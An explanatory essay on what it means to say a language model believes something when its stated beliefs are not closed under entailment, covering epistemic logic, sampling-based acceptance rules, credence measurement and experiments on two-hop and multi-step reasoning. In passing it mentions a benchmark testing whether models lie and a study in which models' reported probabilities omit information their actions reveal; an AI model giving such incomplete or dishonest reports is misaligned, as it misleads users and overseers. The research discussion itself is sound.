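# What It Means to Say That a Language Model Believes Something When Its Stated Beliefs Are Not Closed Under Entailment

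## Closure and the standard model of belief

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how text tends to continue. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on language models. People who use or study these systems often say that a model believes something, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia or that a certain drug is safe. A statement of the form "S believes that p" is a belief ascription. When S is a language model, the usual evidence for the ascription is that the model affirms p when asked.

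Logicians have a standard theory of what such statements mean. On that theory, anyone who believes two sentences also believes whatever follows from them, and a language model's answers need not fit this pattern. Suppose that a model reliably affirms two sentences:

- p: Amoxicillin is a penicillin.
- p → q: If amoxicillin is a penicillin, people allergic to penicillin should avoid it.

Suppose also that it does not reliably affirm this one:

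- q: People allergic to penicillin should avoid amoxicillin.

It is awkward to say that the model believes q, because it does not affirm q when a user asks about it, but it is also awkward to say that it doesn't, because q only states what the other two sentences together imply. The puzzle does not depend on whether the three sentences are true, and would be the same for a set of falsehoods about an invented drug.

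### Entailment and five closure principles

A set of sentences entails another sentence when there is no consistent way for things to be in which every sentence in the set is true and the other is false. For example, p and p → q together entail q. If we treat p and q as unanalysed units, p alone does not entail q, because p can be true while q is false.

A set is closed under a relation when following the relation never leads out of the set. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* illustrates this with knowledge: someone who knows that grass is green, and knows that this entails that grass is green or the sky is blue, also knows that grass is green or the sky is blue. There are several closure principles for belief, which are easy to confuse. Let φ and ψ stand for any sentences.

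- Closure under implication: if S believes φ, and φ by itself entails ψ, then S believes ψ.
- Closure under believed implication: if S believes φ and also believes φ → ψ, then S believes ψ.
- Closure under logical equivalence: if φ and ψ entail each other, S believes both or neither.
- Closure under conjunction: if S believes φ and S believes ψ, then S believes the single sentence "φ and ψ".
- Belief in all tautologies: S believes every sentence that is true however things are, such as "either amoxicillin is a penicillin or it is not".

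The names vary between writers. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) uses "closed under implication" for what is listed as believed implication, whereas *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) uses the phrase only for implications that hold as a matter of logic.

The amoxicillin case directly concerns believed implication. A model could fully satisfy closure under implication and still not believe q, because neither p nor p → q entails q alone. It would be failing to put the two together. If it also believed the single sentence "p, and if p then q", closure under implication would require it to believe q. So an account that rejects believed implication must also reject either conjunction or implication.

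Conversely, if φ entails ψ, then φ → ψ is a tautology, so an agent who believes all tautologies believes it. If the agent also believes φ, then by closure under believed implication the agent believes ψ. The same two principles give closure under conjunction, through the tautology φ → (ψ → (φ and ψ)). Together, the five principles amount to closure under entailment, which means that S believes everything that follows from S's beliefs, however many of them are needed as premises.

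### Hintikka's definition

The standard theory comes from the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* appeared in 1962. It uses possible worlds. A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be, at which every sentence is either true or false. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives his clause for belief, which in the present notation runs:

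S believes φ if and only if φ is true in every possible world compatible with what S believes.

The clause specifies a structure for belief. Each agent has one set of worlds, those its beliefs leave open, and it believes exactly the sentences that are true in every world in that set. The more an agent believes, the fewer worlds it leaves open. Because the word "believes" appears on both sides, the clause will not explain belief to someone who has no notion of it.

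If p and q are the only propositions, there are four possible worlds. Logicians treat p → q as false only in the world where p is true and q is false.

| World | p | q | p → q | Open to an agent who believes p and p → q? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes |
| 2 | true | false | false | no |
| 3 | false | true | true | no |
| 4 | false | false | true | no |

Belief in p rules out worlds 3 and 4, where p is false, and belief in p → q rules out world 2, where p is true and q is false. That leaves only world 1, where q is true, so the agent believes q. The agent believes q without having inferred it, because the definition of belief includes no reasoning step that an agent could skip or get wrong.

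The other principles follow just as quickly:

- If φ entails ψ, then ψ is true wherever φ is, so a φ that is true throughout the open worlds brings ψ with it.
- Equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds, and nothing else in the definition could separate them.
- If φ is true at every open world and ψ is true at every open world, each of those worlds makes "φ and ψ" true.
- A tautology is true at every world whatever, and therefore at the open ones.

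Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) describe the general case in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*. If every world makes all the sentences in some collection true, every world also makes their logical consequences true, so the agent believes those consequences too. Logicians call this strong property logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella point out, however, that in computer security one may want to reason about an adversary who cannot factor a large number, and such an adversary cannot be logically omniscient.

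Hintikka himself saw the difficulty, writing that a person who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, 2019). His first response was to keep the logic but change the vocabulary. Calling people inconsistent suggests that they are irrational or dishonest, but someone who has missed a distant consequence is neither. He proposed instead calling q "defensible" given what the person knows, and the denial of q "indefensible". Critics replied that this applies a pejorative label to a proposition when the limitation is the person's.

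Another way of keeping the logic has lasted better. Klassen and colleagues trace it to an interpretation that Hintikka mentioned but did not favour, and that Hector Levesque took up in 1984. On this reading, the definition describes implicit belief, which covers whatever holds in every world compatible with the agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. The model in the example then implicitly believes q, and there is no paradox. The drawback is that ascribing this belief no longer indicates what the model will say about q, which is presumably what a patient with an allergy wants to know.

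### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into a probability distribution over the next token. The system draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because this draw, called sampling, is random, the same question can get "yes" on one occasion and a hedge or a "no" on another. The system divides every score by a setting called temperature before it computes the probabilities, and a lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the probability of "Yes" rises to about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at temperature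 2. Near zero, the system picks the most likely token almost every time, so repeated answers look unanimous even though the underlying scores have not changed.

The scores depend on all the preceding text, or context, including the operator's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the exact wording of the question. What the model learned in training stays fixed between conversations, while the context ordinarily starts afresh. This matters for closure because if a model has just affirmed p and p → q, both sentences are in the context when the user asks about q, and they can make "yes" more likely. If the user asks the three questions in separate conversations, the context for q contains neither of the earlier answers.

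Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is sampled text that becomes part of the context for the answer. A model that hedges about q when it must reply immediately may affirm q if it can first write down that amoxicillin is a penicillin and add the conditional. Hintikka's definition cannot represent this difference, because under it an agent who believes p and p → q already believes q. The difference also means that the question of whether the model affirms q has no answer until someone specifies the context, the amount of reasoning, and how often it does so out of how many tries.

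### Four ways to miss a consequence

"Does not reliably affirm q" covers several kinds of behaviour, and theories of belief treat them differently.

A model is silent about q when it does not volunteer q. For example, a user asks for a short description of amoxicillin, and the model covers its uses and side effects but does not mention allergies. Any account of belief can allow this, since nobody voices everything they believe. Hintikka's definition, for instance, concerns what S believes, whether or not S mentions it.

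A model withholds q if it does not affirm q when asked, but replies that the answer depends or that it is not sure. If the test of believing a sentence is affirming it when asked, then a model that affirms p and p → q but withholds q violates closure under believed implication.

The model denies q when it affirms the negation of q, for example by telling the user that amoxicillin is fine for people with a penicillin allergy. Denial is a much bigger problem for the standard theory than withholding. No world makes p, p → q and not-q all true, so if the model believes all three, no world is left open. Every sentence is then trivially true throughout the open worlds, because there are none in which it is false, so on this theory one such denial would make the model believe everything. Halpern and Pucella note the same result for knowledge: an agent who considers no world possible "knows" even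 a plain falsehood. Logicians usually prevent this with an axiom, known as D, under which nobody believes both a sentence and its negation. With D, there is always at least one open world, so the theory cannot describe an agent who believes p, p → q and not-q.

A model shows rewording failure when it affirms a sentence in one wording but not in an equivalent one. For example, it says yes to "people allergic to penicillin should avoid amoxicillin" but not to "amoxicillin is a drug that people allergic to penicillin should avoid". This breaks closure under logical equivalence, a principle that also covers many sentences that are not paraphrases of each other. Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III, a seventeenth-century king of England. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to a longer sentence that adds that England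 either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France. The king could have had a view on the short sentence, but it would be odd to credit him with a view on the long one, because he had no concept of nuclear war.

A theory weaker than Hintikka's can permit some of these failures and rule out others. Klassen and colleagues describe one, the loose neighbourhood semantics, in which the agent has several sets of worlds instead of one and believes a sentence if it is true at every world in at least one set. Suppose one set contains every world where p is true, and another contains every world where p → q is true. The agent then believes p and believes p → q but does not believe q, because q is false at world 2 of the table, which is in the first set, and at world 4, which is in the second. So withholding is possible. If the agent also has a third set, containing every world where q is false, it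 denies q as well, without believing everything. Rewording failure remains impossible, since equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds.

The pattern reverses if the agent has a single non-empty set of worlds and believes only the sentences that are true at every world in that set and appear on a certain list. The list may omit q, which allows withholding, or include one wording of q but not another, which allows rewording failure. Denial is impossible whatever the list contains, because not-q is false at every world where p and p → q are true. A model that denies q therefore needs a different theory from one that shows only rewording failure, and neither of these two theories, as it stands, fits a model that does both.

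### Two families of account

The theory with a list belongs to the family of awareness logics. These logics keep Hintikka's worlds but count a sentence as an explicit belief only if it is also in the agent's awareness set, the list of formulas the logic treats the agent as aware of. The other family, doxastic-state semantics (from the Greek for "belief"), has no separate list. On this approach, a belief ascription is true because of the agent's belief state or states. An agent may have several such states, or the states may be built from something other than complete possible worlds.

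*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) presents early logics for humans or machines with limited powers of reasoning. One requires an agent to be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. Another treats the agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, and lets the clusters contradict one another.

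## From sampled answers to a list of stated beliefs

To test a logic of belief against a language model, researchers first have to work out which sentences the model believes. A single answer is weak evidence, because the next sample may differ. Researchers therefore collect many answers and use an acceptance rule to decide, from the counts, whether each sentence passes. A sentence that passes is a stated belief of the model, relative to that rule.

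### From a sentence to a count

For the amoxicillin example, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Choose a sentence and write one or more questions that ask about it, such as "Should people allergic to penicillin avoid amoxicillin?"
2. Fix the context: the operator's instructions, any earlier conversation, and whether the model may reason before it answers. Ask about p, p → q and q in separate conversations, so that one answer cannot influence another.
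3. Draw n answers to each question, keeping the sampling settings the same.
4. Group the answers by meaning. "Yes", "Absolutely" and "They should, since it is a penicillin" all count as affirmations. Denials form another group, and hedges and refusals a third.
5. Apply the acceptance rule, for example that the model must affirm the sentence in at least 90% of samples.

Sampling settings can change whether a sentence counts as a stated belief. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible replies, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.15 raises a 60% rate of "Yes" to about 94%, so q passes a 90% rule although the model is unchanged. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise the same problem about top-p sampling, in which the system draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen cut-off. A low cut-off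 makes almost any model look consistent. They suggest using temperature 1 with no effective cut-off, so that the samples follow the probabilities the model learned in training.

Wording matters too. Suppose a tester splits 100 samples for q equally between two wordings, and the model affirms one of them 48 times out of 50 and the other 12 times out of 50. The total is 60. A model that affirms each wording 30 times out of 50 also scores 60, but only the first model shows a rewording failure. It is safer to count each wording separately before adding the counts together. (Pooling answers that a model gives while playing different personas raises the further question of whether they belong to one believer.)

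An acceptance rule can require consistency across related questions instead of a percentage. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, uses such a rule to identify beliefs, and larger models passed its consistency checks more often. This is a sensible way to screen out unstable answers before looking for lies. But it would work poorly for studying closure if the related questions included a sentence's consequences, because the list would then leave out any sentence whose consequences the model rejected.

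### What coherent counts look like

Suppose we sample a model's answer about each sentence 100 times, and it affirms p 97 times, p → q 95 times and q 60 times. If we count a sentence as a stated belief when the model affirms it at least 90% of the time, the list includes p and p → q but not q, so it is not closed under believed implication.

We can also ask whether the three numbers could be probabilities from one coherent distribution. A coherent distribution divides a total probability of 1 among the possible worlds, and the probability of a sentence is the sum over the worlds where it is true. With p and q there are four worlds:

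- p → q is false only where p is true and q is false. Since P(p → q) = 0.95, that world has probability 0.05.
- p is false in two worlds. Since P(p) = 0.97, they have probability 0.03 between them.
- That leaves 0.92 for the world where p and q are both true.

So q has a probability of at least 0.92. In general:

P(q) ≥ P(p) + P(p → q) − 1

The only other world where q is true is one of the two that share the 0.03, so P(q) can be at most 0.95. Sampling error aside, no coherent distribution that gives p and p → q their observed rates can give q a rate of 60%.

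People may not usually mean "if p, then q" in the logician's sense, on which it is true whenever p is false, so a model's answers about the conditional may instead reflect how probable q is given p. In that case, P(q) would be at least 0.97 × 0.95, which is still about 0.92.

Now suppose the counts are 92 for p, 92 for p → q and 84 for q. These are coherent, because q meets the bound of 0.92 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.84. They fit a distribution that gives 0.84 to the world where p and q are both true, 0.08 to the world where p is true and q is false, and 0.08 to the world where both are false. The 90% rule still accepts p and p → q but rejects q, so here the closure failure comes from the rule. Each premise has only an 8% chance of error, but these chances can add up to 16% for the conclusion, which exceeds the 10% that the rule allows.

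### The lottery and the preface

Philosophers have known about this effect since the 1960s and discuss it in connection with the Lockean thesis, the view that it is rational to believe a sentence when its probability is above some threshold. The best-known difficulty for the thesis is Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961. In a lottery with ten tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.9 probability of losing, so a 90% rule accepts "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on for all ten. It also accepts "one of the tickets will win", so the eleven sentences it accepts cannot all be true.

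A stricter threshold also fails if the lottery is large enough. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) presents the argument that a threshold of 1 − ε fails with about 1/ε tickets, so a 99% threshold fails with about a hundred. *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* (2013) shows errors adding up in the same way in a lottery with a million participants. If the claim that a given person will lose has an error bound of ε, the claim that nobody will win has an error bound of a million times ε.

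In David Makinson's preface paradox of 1965, an author carefully checks each statement in a book and believes it, but also believes that the book contains at least one mistake, because long books generally do. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each has a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is about 5%. The author seems reasonable, even though the beliefs cannot all be true.

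In the lottery paradox, when one ticket loses, the others become more likely to win, whereas in the preface paradox, one correct claim in a book need not make the next any less likely to be correct. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished the paradoxes on this basis. *Probabilistic Acceptance* rejects this distinction, citing work by Goodwin and Neufeld on real state lotteries in which the tickets are independent and the paradox still arises.

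One response is to give up closure under conjunction, the requirement that an agent who believes each of two claims also believe their conjunction. In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), someone asked whether a given lottery ticket will win answers with a flat "no", but someone asked whether two given tickets will both lose says "I don't know" and offers a probability. The paper calls this "not unreasonable". On this view, an agent can withhold assent from a consequence of its beliefs without making a mistake, and a language model that does the same is not irrational for doing so.

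With a threshold on coherent probabilities, closure under entailment can fail only when beliefs are conjoined. If φ alone entails ψ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is, so ψ is at least as probable as φ and passes the threshold whenever φ does. Therefore, a set of threshold beliefs that is closed under conjunction is also closed under entailment, as *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) notes.

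### Telling the threshold from the model

These facts help to distinguish failures caused by the threshold from failures in the model's answers. A threshold cannot by itself produce a rewording failure, because equivalent sentences have the same probability. It also cannot make a model affirm φ but withhold something that φ alone entails. It cannot produce a denial in the amoxicillin case, because if p and p → q each have a probability of at least 0.9, q has a probability of at least 0.8, so not-q has at most 0.2, well below the 0.9 needed for acceptance. If any of these failures appears under a 90% rule and is too large to be sampling error, it comes from the model's answers.

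Withholding q is the ambiguous case, so we compare the rate for q with the bound. The shortfall is P(p) + P(p → q) − 1 − P(q), and a positive value means the rates are incoherent. Because each rate is estimated from 100 samples, the shortfall needs a confidence interval. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of r(1 − r)/100 over the three observed rates r, and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The counts below are invented.

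| Affirmed out of 100: p, p → q, q | Lowest coherent rate for q | Shortfall (95% interval), in points | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 95, 60 | 92% | 32 (21 to 43) | the model's answers |
| 92, 92, 84 | 84% | 0 (−10 to 10) | the threshold is enough to explain it |
| 97, 95, 88 | 92% | 4 (−4 to 12) | undecided |

A hundred samples is enough for the first row but not for the third. The data in the second row are also consistent with a real shortfall of several points, and reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 430 samples of each sentence. Noise can also change the verdicts. A count of 92 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 85% to 96%, so p itself might fail the 90% rule if the tester repeated the experiment.

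The intervals are accurate only if the samples are independent. If a tester takes ten samples for each of ten wordings, answers to the same wording will tend to agree, so the intervals will be too narrow.

### Do the counts measure belief?

The bound applies to probabilities, so we can use it to draw conclusions about a model's degrees of belief (credences) only if the rate at which the model affirms a sentence matches its credence in that sentence. It is not obvious that the two match. A person who is 70% sure that it will rain and must answer yes or no will probably say "yes" every time, not 70 times out of 100. Likewise, a model might have a coherent credence of 0.92 in q and still affirm it in only 60% of samples, perhaps because its training encouraged hedging on medical questions.

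Keeling and Street make three claims about ascribing credences to language models. The first, a semantic claim, is that scientists who ascribe credences generally mean it literally. Many of these scientists want to train honest systems, and they worry that a model might merely imitate a person whose confidence is well judged. That worry only makes sense if the model has its own confidence, distinct from the confidence it imitates. If the scientists only wanted useful confidence scores, it would not matter whether the scores reflected anything inside the model.

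Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that language models may plausibly have credences, or degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might best explain some abilities, such as describing a simulated space after moving through it by text commands, but statistical patterns in language might explain these too. Researchers can also train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, and such probes do better than chance. They reply that this shows the activity carries information about truth, but not that the states carrying it are beliefs, let alone credences.

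The epistemic claim matters most here. Even if models have credences, the methods for measuring them may not track the truth, in which case credence ascriptions based on those methods would generally be false. They consider three methods:

- **Asking the model how confident it is.** The reply is itself a random sample, so any one report may miss.
- **Counting answers over repeated trials.** If the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, the researcher infers a credence of about 95%. The recommended sampling settings remove one source of distortion, but nobody has given a positive reason to expect the model's credence to show up in the frequencies.
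- **Reading the probability of "Yes" directly from the model.** This ignores "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up all the affirmative tokens helps, but the sums for yes and no still don't reach 1, because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens. Dividing by the total for yes and no fixes that, but leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the sentence. It is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". And the probabilities change when the question is reworded.

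Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, are more optimistic and propose an account of credence based on next-token probabilities alone. They accept that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, since its internal states succeed by matching the text, whether or not the text is true. But they argue that further training that rewards truthful answers can turn those states into beliefs. I think this is a reasonable argument that some models have beliefs. It gives weaker support for treating a 60% rate of "yes" as a credence of 0.6, because the same training can also reward helpful or concise answers, which changes the probabilities too.

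The best reply to the epistemic doubt is to check the measurements against something else the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models diagnostic tasks from four medical settings. They asked for the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation, and for a choice of action in a separate one. They then ran two tests. The first checked whether the action helps predict the patient's true condition once the reported probability is known, which it should not do if that probability captures all the information the model has. The second checked whether the choices shift, as they should, towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient has the condition as the reported probability rises. The tests do not assume particular preferences, and they allow for some randomness in the choices.

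The reports were incomplete, since the models' actions revealed information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. So reported credences are connected to how models act, at least on these tasks. Yamin and colleagues point out that the method works with any way of eliciting a probability, so a researcher could apply it to affirmation rates. For amoxicillin, this would mean giving the model many cases with known outcomes and checking whether its prescriptions fit a credence of 0.6 or one closer to 0.92.

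This does not fully answer Keeling and Street, who ask about real mental states that cause behaviour, because a model could behave like an agent with certain credences without having any. But it does mean a bad measurement can fail a test, which is most of what we can ask of a purely behavioural method. Their doubt also does not affect the list of stated beliefs, because that list only records what a model affirms under a given rule.

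### Agreement across contexts

A proposal from 2026 aims to get closer to entailment itself. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, treat a language model as a mixture of views, each of which is a possible world v with a probability P(v). For a prompt f and a response g, they define the probability that f entails g as:

P(f ⊨ g) = 1 − (the total probability of the worlds where f is true and g is false)

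This notion is weaker than logical entailment, since it is just the probability of the conditional f → g. With the first set of invented counts, the probability that p entails q is 0.95, although p does not logically entail q. The probability would also be high for any f to which the model assigned a very low probability, whatever g was.

Wu and colleagues regard the underlying probabilities as ill-defined, so they do not estimate this quantity directly. They assume that different contexts act like samples of different worlds, so an answer the model really supports should stay the same when the context changes. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency (C3), is 1 minus a normalised distance between the distribution of answers to the original question and the distribution of answers to the same question with an extra sentence in front. The extra sentence should be on the same topic but have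 no bearing on the answer. For example, they put a sentence about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

They collected 30 answers to each question with the added sentences and 30 without, at temperature 1. GPT-4.1 wrote the added sentences, and a smaller model judged whether two answers were equivalent. The main study covered 16 models, all older than today's leading systems, and six benchmarks of arithmetic, statistics, common sense, factual knowledge and programming. They tested ten more models on the statistics benchmark only.

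C3 predicted correctness better than agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, agreement across paraphrases, or the model's own reported confidence. The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model usually gets right scores higher than one it usually gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. On the arithmetic problems, C3 averaged 0.917, against 0.861 for repeated answers. Its lead over repeated answers was smaller on a set of hard factual questions (0.823 against 0.792) and on statistics (0.597 against 0.577), where C3 did only slightly better than guessing. Reported confidence was close to chance throughout.

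The method depends on the added sentences being neutral. On the statistics benchmark, they did not systematically raise or lower the number of correct answers, though this doesn't rule out an effect in individual cases. Stable answers can also be wrong, as Wu and colleagues warn. They found a group of questions on which models gave the same wrong answer in every context.

A more basic problem for closure is that C3 is computed for one question at a time. Suppose the model affirms p, p → q and q at rates of 97%, 95% and 60%, whatever sentence comes first. The distributions with and without the added sentence are then the same, so C3 is about 1 for all three questions, even though the three rates are incoherent. The score for q is also misleading on its own, because a model that affirms q only 60% of the time does not clearly support any answer. The results are good evidence that stable answers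 are more often correct, but they don't show whether a model's answers to different questions are logically coherent.

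## Measured failures of closure in language models

To find closure failures, researchers have to ask a model several related questions and compare the answers. Most experiments so far used models from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores do not describe the leading systems of late 2026. The experiments still show which kinds of failure occur and under what conditions.

### Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion

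The closest match to the amoxicillin example comes from Leap-of-Thought, a collection of short statements published in 2020. A typical item is the triple "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested 14 models on these triples. They kept 696 of the 1,289 triples and discarded the rest because of wrong labels or statements with no clear answer. Most of the models had to reply with only 1 for yes or 0 for no, so they could not reason in writing first. The temperature was zero.

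Among triples where the model accepts both premises, the coherence score is the percentage in which it also accepts the conclusion. Among triples where the model accepts the linking statement ("A blackbird is a bird") but rejects the conclusion, contrapositive coherence is the percentage in which it also rejects the other premise, as logic requires.

| Model | Coherence | Contrapositive coherence |
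|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 72.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.0% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 87.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 88.6% | 85.8% |

So GPT-4 rejected the conclusion in about 15% of the cases where it had accepted both premises. The two columns are not independent evidence, because both count the triples that the model answers with yes, yes and no, and they differ only in what they divide that count by. There was no clear trend with model size, as Claude Instant, a small model, had the highest coherence of all.

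These failures are recorded as denials, but the models had no way to hedge, so some of the "no" answers may be cases of withholding judgment.

If 1 and 0 are the only possible replies, a model at temperature zero answers yes whenever the probability of "1" is above one half. With this 50% threshold, a model can accept two premises and deny the conclusion they entail even if its probabilities are coherent. For example, if each premise has a probability of 0.7, the conclusion's probability can be as low as 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and at that value the answers are yes, yes and no. Some of the 15% could have arisen in this way, but single answers at temperature zero are not enough to determine how many.

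English sentences such as "Birds have wings" are generalisations, and people often accept generalisations that have exceptions. Someone who agrees that birds can fly and that a penguin is a bird, but denies that penguins can fly, has made no mistake. Ward and colleagues removed many bad items, but they did not ask whether each statement was true without exception, so the scores may overstate the number of real closure failures.

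### Two-step questions without written reasoning

Other researchers test whether a model can combine two facts that it learned separately. The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires one fact about the song and another about John Lennon. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the person or thing that links the facts (here, Lennon) the bridge entity. They look for cases where a model answers both single-step questions correctly but gets the combined question wrong. In the simplest designs, the model must answer immediately.

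A correct answer to a two-hop question is hard to interpret, because the model may have seen it in its training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together, so a model could reach the right answer without using the year. They therefore exclude questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

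Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned (further trained) four models on sentences about fictional people. One fact might be that Russ's spouse is Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The dataset had 693 such pairs of facts, with each question worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models the task. The test used the other 243 pairs.

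Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all recalled the individual facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. This failure counts as withholding, because the models do not affirm the right city when asked for it. Naming a wrong city may only be a guess, even though it looks like denial, because the instructions required an answer.

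The result changed when Balesni and colleagues changed how the models met the facts:

- When both facts appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt itself, Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning.
- When the first fact was invented but the second was a real one from the model's original training, accuracy rose to about 20%. For example, the model learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that language.

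The 20% figure understates how often Llama 3 8B combined two facts when it knew both. The model knew only about 65% of the real facts when asked about them directly, so it combined the two in perhaps a third of the cases where it could have. The figure also rules out the view that these models cannot combine separately learned facts at all without writing out intermediate steps.

Writing out the intermediate step helps so much because language models process text through layers in a fixed order. To answer a two-hop question in one pass, the model must find the bridge entity in an earlier layer and use it to look up the second fact in a later one. If it writes "Hay" first, the name becomes input to the first layer, and the second lookup can use every layer. Balesni and colleagues tested whether the order of storage was the whole problem by training the first facts into the lower layers of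 Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones. Accuracy without written reasoning stayed close to chance. They suspect that the model represents "Hay" in one form when the name is an answer and needs another form to look something up.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for a similar explanation in a much smaller system. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on artificial symbols to control everything it learned. The training data contained all the individual facts, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already appeared in such questions. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long the training lasted.

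The model's lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly in both cases. But when a fact had appeared in training only on its own, the lower layers had retrieved the answer, and the upper layers had learned only to pass it on, not to retrieve it themselves. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that text passed through the same layers twice, the model did much better on the questions it had failed. At least in this small model, then, the missing consequence was not a sign of missing knowledge. The number of inferential steps also does not predict which consequences a model will miss, because a model can answer one question and miss another of the same logical form, depending on how the relevant facts appeared in training.

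Evidence on larger and newer models is thinner. A revised version of the study by Balesni and colleagues includes real-world questions for 19 models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. It counts only questions where the model knew both facts. The models still did worse without written reasoning, although the gap may shrink as models grow. The study left out models that always reason before answering, because they can't be reliably stopped from doing so. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a training method that brings two-hop accuracy close to that of written reasoning. The method beat others that don't use written reasoning by more than 20% on one test and 7% on another. So the failure is not permanent, but these results don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 would fail if they had to answer without reasoning first.

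### Longer chains, with reasoning allowed

Written reasoning does not guarantee that a model reaches every consequence. Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *DEDUCE*, measured how well models keep up with the consequences of a set of premises as the chain gets longer. Their measure, deductive consistency, depends on two numbers. The tester gives the model a problem together with the first k steps of a correct solution, and then checks the value that the model reaches l steps later:

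DedCons(k, l) = the share of problems in which the model's solution contains the correct value l steps beyond the k steps supplied

Suppose someone has two books, of 60 and 12 pages, and eight days to read them. The first step gives a total of 72 pages, and the second gives 9 pages a day. With k = 0 and l = 2, the tester supplies neither step and checks whether the model reaches 9. With k = 1 and l = 1, the tester supplies the total of 72 and again checks whether the model reaches 9. The tester can thus separate trouble with many premises from trouble with many steps. A perfect reasoner would score 1 for every k and l.

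The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Models may have memorised these, so Pandey and colleagues changed the numbers and used a program to calculate the new correct values. After filtering, 165 problems remained. On the altered problems, consistency fell by 15% to 30% as the number of steps rose from one to five. The number of premises made little difference, although no problem had more than seven.

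They summarise each model by its base, which is its consistency at one step, and its decay, which is how far a straight line fitted to its scores drops from the shortest chains to the longest. They also ran the test on SynDeduct, a set of artificial problems with longer chains.

| Model | GSM8K, altered: base | Decay | SynDeduct: base | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
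| Qwen 2.5 Math 72B | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Small errors at each step are enough to produce a decline of this size. If each extra step goes wrong between 4% and 9% of the time, consistency falls by 15% to 30% over four extra steps. Arithmetic slips were more common than mistakes of logic, which fits this explanation. On the standard theory of belief, the distinction between the two hardly matters, because 60 plus 12 is 72 in every possible world. A believer who gets the sum wrong has therefore failed at closure just as much as one who misapplies a rule.

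Most of these failures resemble denial, because a model that writes 74 has affirmed something incompatible with the correct answer. The measure also counts solutions that never mention the value, which are closer to silence.

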